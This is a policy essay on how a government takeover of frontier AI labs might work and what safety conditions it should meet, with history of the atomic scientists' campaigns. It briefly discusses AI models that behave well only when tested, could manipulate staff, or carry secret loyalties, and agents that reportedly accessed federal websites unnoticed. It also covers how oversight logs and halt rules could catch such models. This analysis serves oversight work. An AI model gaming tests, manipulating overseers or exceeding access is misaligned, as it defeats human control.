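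Congress could guard against that, although it tends to grant power freely in an emergency. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hastily after the attacks of September 2001. He wants lawmakers to pass at least a minimal AI law before the next shock and favors the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that provides for independent evaluators. The bill would also require labs to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, according to IFP.

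Neither proposes emergency rules specifically for a takeover. By inference, a draft of such rules could require the executive to brief named congressional leaders within two days, give their technical advisers the labs' safety cases, and end the takeover after 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

Leicht and IFP both want stronger protection for whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover people who report dangers to public safety or national security. In a classified project, though, an engineer with concerns also needs someone who is legally allowed to hear the details. Congress could select a few technically trained staff and get them security clearances in advance, though this suggestion is again an inference.

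### MIRI's questions about a "US National Project"

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think a government race to superintelligence would be unacceptably dangerous, but they study it because they consider it likely. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions, organized around four scenarios that they rate on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
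|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. They imply that a national project would reduce misuse compared with today but make war and tyranny more likely, and that the risk of losing control is high either way. The project could also fail at its own goals, for example if China took the lead or superintelligence did not overcome nuclear deterrence.

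Several of their questions bear directly on a sudden takeover. One is which of the labs' institutions, such as safety teams and model evaluations, should carry over into the project. They suggest improving these now so that the project inherits better versions. Another is what safety research the project should give to AI systems once those systems can do it. Leading researchers could prepare lists of well-defined problems while they still have time.

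Advocates could also work out how the project would bring in other developers, at home and abroad. Barnett and Scher think it could be especially useful to do this early because a merger might be "very rushed and chaotic". But an advocate who hopes to avoid a merger has good reason not to work on this, since a plan would mostly help the people carrying out the merger.

They also ask how a project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous, and who would have the authority to turn it into an effort to halt AI development worldwide. The first weeks may be the best time for that change, because officials would already control the few developers that had to stop, and the project would not yet have a large staff and budget committed to racing. This is an inference, but if it is right, officials need to have a plan for a halt before the crisis.

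### Preparations that are useful without a takeover

IFP limits itself to measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. It also rules out new regulatory bodies that someone is likely to misuse. Six of its 23 recommendations would make the government more capable in a crisis without merging or buying any lab:

- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would place staff inside the labs and advise a senior official directly.
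- The White House would settle which agency handles which AI risk.
- Intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI development more closely and help labs to catch spies.
- CAISI would write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI capabilities, with danger thresholds and plans for moving researchers and computing power into safety work.
- Congress would require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.
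- Agencies would build the secure cluster.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a way to find such measures. They wrote varied crisis scenarios and asked which government capabilities each would require. A capability is "no-regret" in a given scenario if it helps without doing serious harm, and the best ones are no-regret in many scenarios. Getting institutions to work together ranked highest, so they recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that officials already have working relationships with the labs.

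In their pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Coordination helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4% of them, while the ability to contain a deployed model was decisive in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that prepared only the most widely useful ones might still fail.

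The table sorts the main preparations by whether they need a takeover to be worth having.

| Preparation | Where it comes from | Useful without a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safety cases | Barnett and Scher | Yes, for any decision to train or release a model |
| Reserve of cleared specialists | Institute for Law & AI | Yes, in any AI emergency |
| Cleared safety staff at each lab | Inference | Yes, for classified testing |
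| Stronger CAISI | IFP | Yes |
| Stronger independent evaluators | Leicht | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | IFP and Leicht | Yes |
| Lead agencies and contacts with labs | Mengesha and colleagues | Yes |
| Secure government cluster | IFP | Yes, but it also makes a takeover easier |
| Interim rule on stopping and restarting runs | Inference | No |
| Emergency oversight law that expires | Inference | No |
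| Plan for absorbing other developers | A question posed by Barnett and Scher | No |

People who disagree about a state project can still agree on most of the measures in the rows marked "yes". Supporters get a better-prepared government and opponents get stronger checks on private labs, without either side conceding that a takeover is coming. These measures also give officials little reason to consider a takeover. The secure cluster and CAISI's staff inside the labs are partial exceptions, because they would give officials somewhere to store the weights and people who know where the weights are.

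The earlier model of when planning is worthwhile can illustrate the difference. As before, a future without a takeover is worth 60 and an unprepared takeover 30. Let the initial chance of a takeover be 5%. Suppose a broadly useful measure raises those values to 61 and 32, while a takeover plan raises only the value of a takeover, to 40. Each also adds one percentage point to the chance of a takeover. The broadly useful measure then raises expected value by 0.76 points and the takeover plan by 0.30, although the plan raises the value of a takeover by five times as much. The plan is better only if the initial chance of a takeover is above about 10%.

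These numbers are a reason to start with the broadly useful work. But the takeover-specific rules in the table are short, and a few people could draft them in weeks. Waiting until a takeover looked likely would be a mistake, because in a case like the invented one, advocates would then have about 12 days to write them.

### Who is doing this work

Some organizations are publicly preparing for AI emergencies. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. The one closest to a takeover appears in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). As Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and turns to the US government. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani,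 Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, recommends better protection for weights and a stronger safety culture among developers. Mengesha and colleagues ran their pilot with a team of five and no direct funding.

Most of this work concerns how a government should respond to dangerous AI, and much less of it covers what happens to a lab's safety work when the government takes over the lab. The labs do not publish how many of their safety researchers hold security clearances, or whether they have a plan for handing over a model in an emergency.

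The government's plans are just as hard to see. Leicht is sure that someone on President Biden's National Security Council worked out how quickly existing law could turn a lab into something close to a government body, but he offers no evidence. He reports that in 2026 the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models. Outside evaluators therefore cannot check whether the framework gives them any role in a crisis.

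## What safety conditions should a state project have to meet?

Advocates who doubt that a state AGI project is wise could still back one on the right terms. Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson oppose merging AGI efforts into a single project partly because they know of no design that would keep it from abusing its power, so a convincing design would remove much of their objection. Hastings-Woodhouse is neutral, but her *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes seven safeguards that advocates could demand.

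She announces four priorities for the project but describes only three: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to stay able to give up the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. The first two are meant to prevent loss of control. The third is meant to prevent war, because leaders would need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence and without provoking retaliation. She thinks this may be impossible, and that leaders should turn to diplomacy if it is.

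Leaders could misjudge how hard alignment is. It is probably hard if deception and other bad behavior persist as models grow, and easier if remedies keep working. But a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

### Noticing danger in time

Her first safeguard would get bad news to leaders quickly. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI used a factor of two for its own tests, Anthropic used four and Google DeepMind used six. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's factor would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

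For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

These channels could help against both loss of control and misuse, but only if the tests find the danger, and tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

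Whistleblower law has a similar gap. It protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

She would also separate the people who estimate risk from the people who decide how much to accept. Suppose the project has promised to stop if the chance of losing control reaches 5%, and an honest estimate is 6%. A team responsible for the training schedule would be tempted to find reasons to write 4%. A separate risk monitoring team would be less tempted, though it would still lack an established method for making the estimate.

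An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and report their findings to Congress, but a president can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

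### The power to halt training

Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. A senior duty officer would carry out the instruction and stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The President could also order a halt, but would have to go through the duty officer because the data center would have no outside connection.

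Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The rule guards against loss of control, but a spy could use it to slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage because a false alarm would be short. A more likely failure is that nobody uses the rule. Stopping a car factory for ten minutes is routine, but a junior engineer who halts the country's most important training run may expect to lose her career if she is wrong.

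A board would make the larger decisions. It would need more than a simple majority to start training, move to later training stages, use the model inside the project for the first time or give it any extra access. The technical team would first have to present a safety case. For comparison, American nuclear regulators expect evidence that a reactor design would have a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

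In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time. She acknowledges that a project following her rules would therefore probably have to pause. Given that prospect, officials who mainly want to beat China would be reluctant to give the board the legal power to stop them, so their reaction to the proposal would be useful evidence of the government's intentions before the project began.

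The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for such a board because the four physicists its Interim Committee consulted were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, since its members make binding rules. She would limit the board to technical safety to keep it from becoming a center of power itself, though she admits that fear of China could still influence its members.

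A president could weaken the board more directly by nominating people who would approve everything or removing those who would not. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, although the law creating the commission lists the grounds for removal.

### Rivals abroad and automated research

The geopolitics division would track Chinese progress. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, which might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. The division would also write plans for five situations: an American pause, a threat of attack, Chinese AGI, theft of the model weights and an attempted coup inside the project.

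This safeguard addresses war and theft, and to some extent concentrated power. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the division in the Defense Department, which might have reasons to overstate the threat. The plan against a coup has a worse problem, since it would be useless if the plotters were in charge of carrying it out.

Her verification project would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an AI treaty. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace in a data center. Engineers might design chips that need a current license to run, or that cannot be linked into large clusters. Because this work would be less secret than the models, foreign researchers could help, as Soviet scientists did in 1988 when the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions.

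Verification could reduce the risk of war and make a pause easier, but it may not be ready in time. RAND thought chip controls might take several years to develop and deploy, while a more optimistic estimate was 18 months for a prototype. Advocates would therefore do better to ask for this work before a state project exists, especially since it would be just as useful if no merger ever happened.

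The last of the seven safeguards would limit how much the project uses AI to speed up AI research. If research went 30 times faster, a team of 100 reviewers might have to grow to 3,000, or check only about 3% of the work as carefully as before. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speedup and clear rules on how much authority to give AI systems. The project would also keep a list of safety research for those systems to do.

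A limit on research speed is difficult to enforce because nobody can measure progress precisely. A waiting period is easier to check. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. An evaluator inside a state project could check compliance by comparing two dates, although staff might evade the rule by calling a new model a minor update.

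### Conditions against abuse of power

Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the general problem of concentrated power from her paper. Forethought addresses it more directly by proposing to keep the project's job as small as possible. The project would train the most capable models and test their safety, but it would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

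A fuller version, from an online discussion, would also let the project build AI agents for its own research, but would ban every other activity and have more than five companies sell the results. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly suggests that one project could license many companies to fine-tune its models. Forethought adds that a law could restrict the project's right to earn money, advertise, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

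This design would end the race between American labs to train ever larger models, while giving the public a choice of suppliers. It would do less to prevent a coup, because the project would still have the best model, including the version that does AI research, and plotters would only need to use it secretly.

Much would also depend on what "almost as good" means. Models three months behind the project's best might be only slightly worse today but far worse once AI was doing most of the research. Sharing the weights with the companies would give thieves more places to steal them from, so the companies might have to fine-tune the models on the project's computers.

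A state project would also need a way to find secret loyalties in its models. Forethought calls for "robust processes" but does not describe any. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers a starting point. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work once its models can greatly speed up AI research. It would use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. Anthropic also recommends that labs have controls strong enough to restrain even their chief executives.

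In a state project, those controls would have to cover the director and the President. Someone independent would also have to review the logs, because an AI reviewer with a secret loyalty could ignore evidence of it. An outside team could search a copy of the logs using a model that the project had not trained. This suggestion is an inference from Anthropic's plan, and it would work only if another lab still had a capable enough model.

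Dangerous uses, such as a cyberattack or domestic surveillance, should need more than one person's consent, as the Harrises propose. Who can dismiss these people matters more than how many there are. If the President can quickly replace any official who refuses, requiring the consent of three officials adds no independent check. A judge or a board member with a fixed term would provide one.

Congress and the courts would also need to know what the project was doing. Under existing law, the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can see the report, except for secret material, within 60 days. AI can change a lot in six months, so a project would also need to report each major training decision. Courts can act only when someone brings a case, and outsiders cannot sue over a program they know nothing about. Congress could therefore let the board sue the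 project in a closed court.

### Conditions about timing and purpose

A promise to pause means little unless the government also states what would trigger the pause and who would decide. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that if the United States stopped because of an imminent danger, it should tell China, show evidence of the danger if possible, and open talks on a treaty. A government unwilling to plan for this probably does not expect to pause.

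Advocates could also require the government to offer China an agreement before the project begins. But officials might deliberately make an offer China would refuse, then use the refusal to justify racing. The best sign of a serious offer would be giving Chinese inspectors the same access to American data centers that American inspectors would get in China, similar to the joint monitoring in Plan A.

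The case for a merger also depends on private development being worse than the alternative, and there is some evidence that it has become worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) described how OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two federal agencies without the company noticing. He objected that the White House Accord named no public authority that could receive reports or punish companies.

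But evidence against the labs doesn't show that the government would do better, since it wrote that accord with them and chose to leave it voluntary. A fair condition would compare the two. Officials could first show that they can run a smaller version of their project, for example by inspecting several labs for a year, finding problems the labs had missed and keeping the labs' secrets. Success would also strengthen the argument for keeping the labs separate and regulating them, though.

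### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Advocates can win the most concessions from officials before a project starts, when officials may still want advocates' public support and testimony, and the cooperation of lab researchers. Afterwards the project has the researchers and the models. Forethought points out that any limits on it would then be policies that officials could reverse.

Policies can change, as Anthropic's promise to pause recently did. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum over Claude the same day, but Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping it.

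Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It added that dangerous thresholds had proved hard to identify, that Washington had become hostile to regulation, and that a company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the promise had been valuable to outsiders because it was binding.

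The promise had been weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same danger threshold. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest change to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause.

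Others took the change much harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any lab worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports. The company also still says it will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

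Anthropic then slowed down even though it had dropped its old promise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay in November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So a developer can still act with restraint after dropping a promise, but only for as long as it chooses.

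A state project would lack some of Anthropic's reasons for backing out, because it would have no American competitor and could call on the intelligence agencies for security. But danger thresholds would be just as hard to identify, and China would replace rival labs as the competitor. A promise to pause "unless China is about to overtake us" would have the same loophole as Anthropic's footnote, except that the evidence for using it would be secret.

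### Promises that are harder to reverse

An internal policy is the easiest kind of commitment to change. Anthropic's chief executive and its head of scaling policy propose revisions to the company's scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic's list of versions shows that version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and that 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed by the end of May. Frequent revision may be sensible for a new technology, but advocates should not trade their support for a policy that the project can rewrite by itself.

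A statute is stronger because the President cannot repeal it alone, but it may go unenforced, as happened when the inspectors general were dismissed. Congress could fund the project for only a few months at a time and require the board's approval before each payment. The project would then run out of money if Congress did nothing, whereas an ordinary safety law depends on Congress acting to enforce it.

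Technical limits vary more than statutes do in how hard they are to remove. The project's engineers could remove a software restriction in an afternoon, but replacing hundreds of thousands of chips that can't be linked into a large cluster would take months, and people outside would probably notice. A license that expires is stronger still if someone outside the project issues it, but its strength then depends on who that is and whether the President can give them orders.

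Foreign inspection is the hardest commitment to break quietly. The US government could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002, less than four years before its first nuclear test. But other countries would know at once, and a nuclear-armed China could respond much more forcefully than Congress could. Because China could respond that way, Washington is least likely to accept this condition, and breaking it could start a war.

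Advocates should insist on a few conditions that are hard to reverse and treat the rest as advice, because the more promises are essential, the less likely it is that all of them will survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state project is worth 70 if it keeps its promises and 30 if it breaks them, while several private labs are worth 50. Supporting the project then makes sense only if it has more than a 50% chance of keeping its promises. If each essential promise has an independent 85% chance of surviving, the chance that all survive is 44% with five promises and 61% with three.

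All of these commitments have to take effect before the project is strong enough to ignore them, so each increase in its power should require someone else's approval. The law should be in force, the board confirmed and the evaluators at work before the labs hand over any weights. Amodei has proposed a suitable role for the evaluators, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes as "embedded evaluators with employee-like access".

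| Condition | Main danger it addresses | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A board must approve each larger training run | Loss of control | Confirm that Congress has given it binding power, and see whether it has ever refused |
| Any technical employee can halt a run | Loss of control | Embedded evaluators hold unannounced drills |
| A separate team estimates the risk | Loss of control and misuse | Cleared congressional staff compare its estimates with what leaders told Congress |
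| New models wait before doing AI research | Loss of control | Evaluators compare the date a model was ready with its first use in research |
| The project only trains and tests models, and shares them | Power concentration | Evaluators test the shared models against the project's best |
| Independent checks for secret loyalties | Power concentration | An outside team searches the training logs with its own AI |
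| Several people must approve dangerous uses | Power concentration and misuse | Find out whether one person can dismiss them all |
| An offer of agreement with China comes first | War | Read the published offer and see whether it opens American sites to inspection |
| Private development is shown to be worse | An unnecessary merger | Compare the labs' incident records with the government's record as an inspector |

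## What did the atomic scientists' political campaigns achieve?

Scientists have tried before to shape a government project they feared. Between 1939 and 1954, physicists in the United States urged the government to take the atomic bomb seriously, objected to how it planned to use the bomb, and fought over who would control atomic energy in peacetime. They won a civilian agency to oversee atomic energy, but the agency did little to restrain the arms race that many of them had predicted.

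### The call for government help

The earliest effort was to keep the science secret. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom splits others, and kept the idea to himself for years. After German chemists split uranium in December 1938, he tried to persuade other physicists to withhold their results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Katja Grace, found that Szilard's push for secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to.

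Szilard then turned to the government. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had worked on together. In the letter, reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, Einstein warned that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. His requests were far more modest than the Manhattan Project. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and find money, perhaps from private donors, to speed up university experiments.

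The Army and Navy had already shown little interest and offered no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Roosevelt was more receptive when the economist Alexander Sachs brought him the letter in October. He set up a committee of civilians and officers, which soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. But the government's first payment, in February 1940, was only $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

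For about the next year, private foundations paid for most of the research and universities carried it out. Einstein wrote again to press for faster work. In one letter, reproduced by the science website Hypertextbook, he supported Sachs's idea of a nonprofit organization with its own trustees that could raise both public and private money. The bomb program might have begun under a very different structure.

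A British report changed the US government's mind. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than people had assumed. A British committee code-named MAUD followed this up and concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US wartime research office, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. In November an American review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million.

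Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned the review to Bush with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that "you had best keep this in your own safe". The Army took over construction that summer, and in September it put General Leslie Groves in charge.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Einstein's letter vital because it led to the first uranium committee. That is fair, but the world's most famous scientist had won only a committee and a few thousand dollars, and 26 months passed between his letter and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. A full project required a credible calculation, an official willing to champion it and a war. Scientists also supplied the calculation, so they did help start the Manhattan Project, though more through technical work than political appeal.

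### Dissent inside the project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 where Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave.

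Security officers then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

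He later asked why others who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. Most often, they told him they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought these people, who at least worried about the question, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

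Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that officials pushed him out. Groves worried that foreigners would carry secrets home after the war, and Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality. This gave the head of the British team a reason to remove him during a diplomatic quarrel over French scientists. Wellerstein still thinks Rotblat's moral convictions were real. Either way, his departure did not slow the project, and it could not influence his colleagues because he kept quiet about his reasons. He first told the story publicly in 1985.

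Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried persuasion instead. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The seven-member committee that wrote it, which included Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report gave two arguments against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. If countries could still agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust an agreement needed. If they could not, using the bomb would start an arms race at once, and the United States would do better to wait five or six years until it had a substantial stockpile. The report did not quite resolve a tension between these arguments. The public demonstration it proposed made sense only if agreement was possible,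 because otherwise it would start the race as surely as an attack would.

The committee's forecast was good. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviets, but the committee had warned that Soviet physicists already understood the basic science.

The report came too late to affect the decision. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's committee finished it, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts what happened next. James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. The physicist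 Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report overlooked the lives the bomb might save. On 16 June the government's scientific panel wrote that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, Szilard and 69 others in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Another 67 people signed at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It went from Compton to another officer and then to Groves, who disliked Szilard and wanted to keep it from Truman. Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there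 filed it as secret, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

None of this changed how the government used the bomb, but it gave the scientists practice in making their case together. The group behind the Franck Report later formed the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They had organized within weeks of Hiroshima, when Congress took up who should control atomic energy.

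### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass a bill that War Department lawyers had helped to draft. The bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have given a new commission custody of all the materials, plants, patents and technical information needed to make nuclear explosives. Military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful jobs, administrator and deputy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that researchers who shared atomic information could have faced fines of up to $100,000 or five years in prison.

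Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the commission would answer to nobody and that its security rules could hide its mistakes from critics. They also feared that secrecy would drive young people out of the field and make it impossible to work with foreign scientists. But Bush testified for the bill alongside Groves, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, found it acceptable, as did Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

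May allowed only one day of hearings, which gave the bill's opponents a complaint that non-physicists could understand. Szilard and others went to Washington, met members of Congress and called the short hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticize the bill. In November scientists from several sites founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of labor unions supported the scientists' demand for civilian control.

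May agreed to a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. The House was ready to move quickly, but the bill stalled in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support after an aide criticized it for neglecting peaceful research. A new Senate committee under Brien McMahon, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics. In December McMahon introduced a replacement bill, and Truman signed the final version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947 the Army handed the program to an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) run by five civilians.

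The scientists deserve much of the credit for defeating the Army's bill. They probably could not have beaten it alone, since senators had their own reasons to want more time and more say. But without the campaign, Congress might well have passed the bill before most members understood it.

The atomic scientists fought over which officials would run the nuclear industry and how openly, but they did not campaign for private ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of nearly all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it, and Congress did not let companies own nuclear reactors until 1954. In the terms of today's AI debate, the scientists were shaping a nationalized industry.

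### What the scientists lost

They lost most clearly on secrecy. McMahon's first draft emphasized research and openness, but Congress added harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In the worst cases, a court could impose the death penalty. The National WWII Museum says that the Act relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge. It did relax the Army's wartime rules, but not nearly as much as the scientists wanted. The AEC's first leaders tried several times to rethink classification fundamentally. Wellerstein blames their failure largely on shocks in 1949 and 1950, including the Soviet nuclear test and the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been a Soviet spy.

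The military also kept a strong influence. Congress added a committee through which the armed services could advise the AEC, and the Act let the President order the commission to hand weapons over to them. Truman left almost all the weapons with the commission, but under Eisenhower and his successors the military took custody of nearly the whole stockpile. Despite civilian control, the stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand by 1953.

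The scientists' largest defeat was over international control of nuclear technology. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider it during the war. In 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The studies that Hatz reviews attribute the failure to growing Cold War hostility, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One study concludes that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

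Franck's committee had warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement harder to reach, and perhaps it did. But Stalin had ample reason to want his own bomb whatever happened at Hiroshima, so negotiations might have failed just as badly after a demonstration in the desert.

### Oppenheimer's security hearing

After the war, Oppenheimer had more formal influence than any of the petitioners ever did. He chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, which in October 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

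In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a hearing followed in April 1954. His accusers cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations, which officials had known about for years. They also brought up a letter Groves had written in 1946, when he was handing the program to the AEC. In it, he recommended removing staff with suspicious records now that the new law provided for FBI investigations. Wellerstein thinks Groves did not have Oppenheimer in mind.

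In June the commission voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been one of the original five civilian commissioners and had led the effort to remove him. The government withdrew the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

The Oppenheimer case showed that civilian control did little to protect a dissenting adviser. Scientists had fought for a civilian commission partly to escape military secrecy, but eight years later that commission used its control over access to secrets to exclude one of the country's best-known scientists.

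### The German bomb and the missile gap

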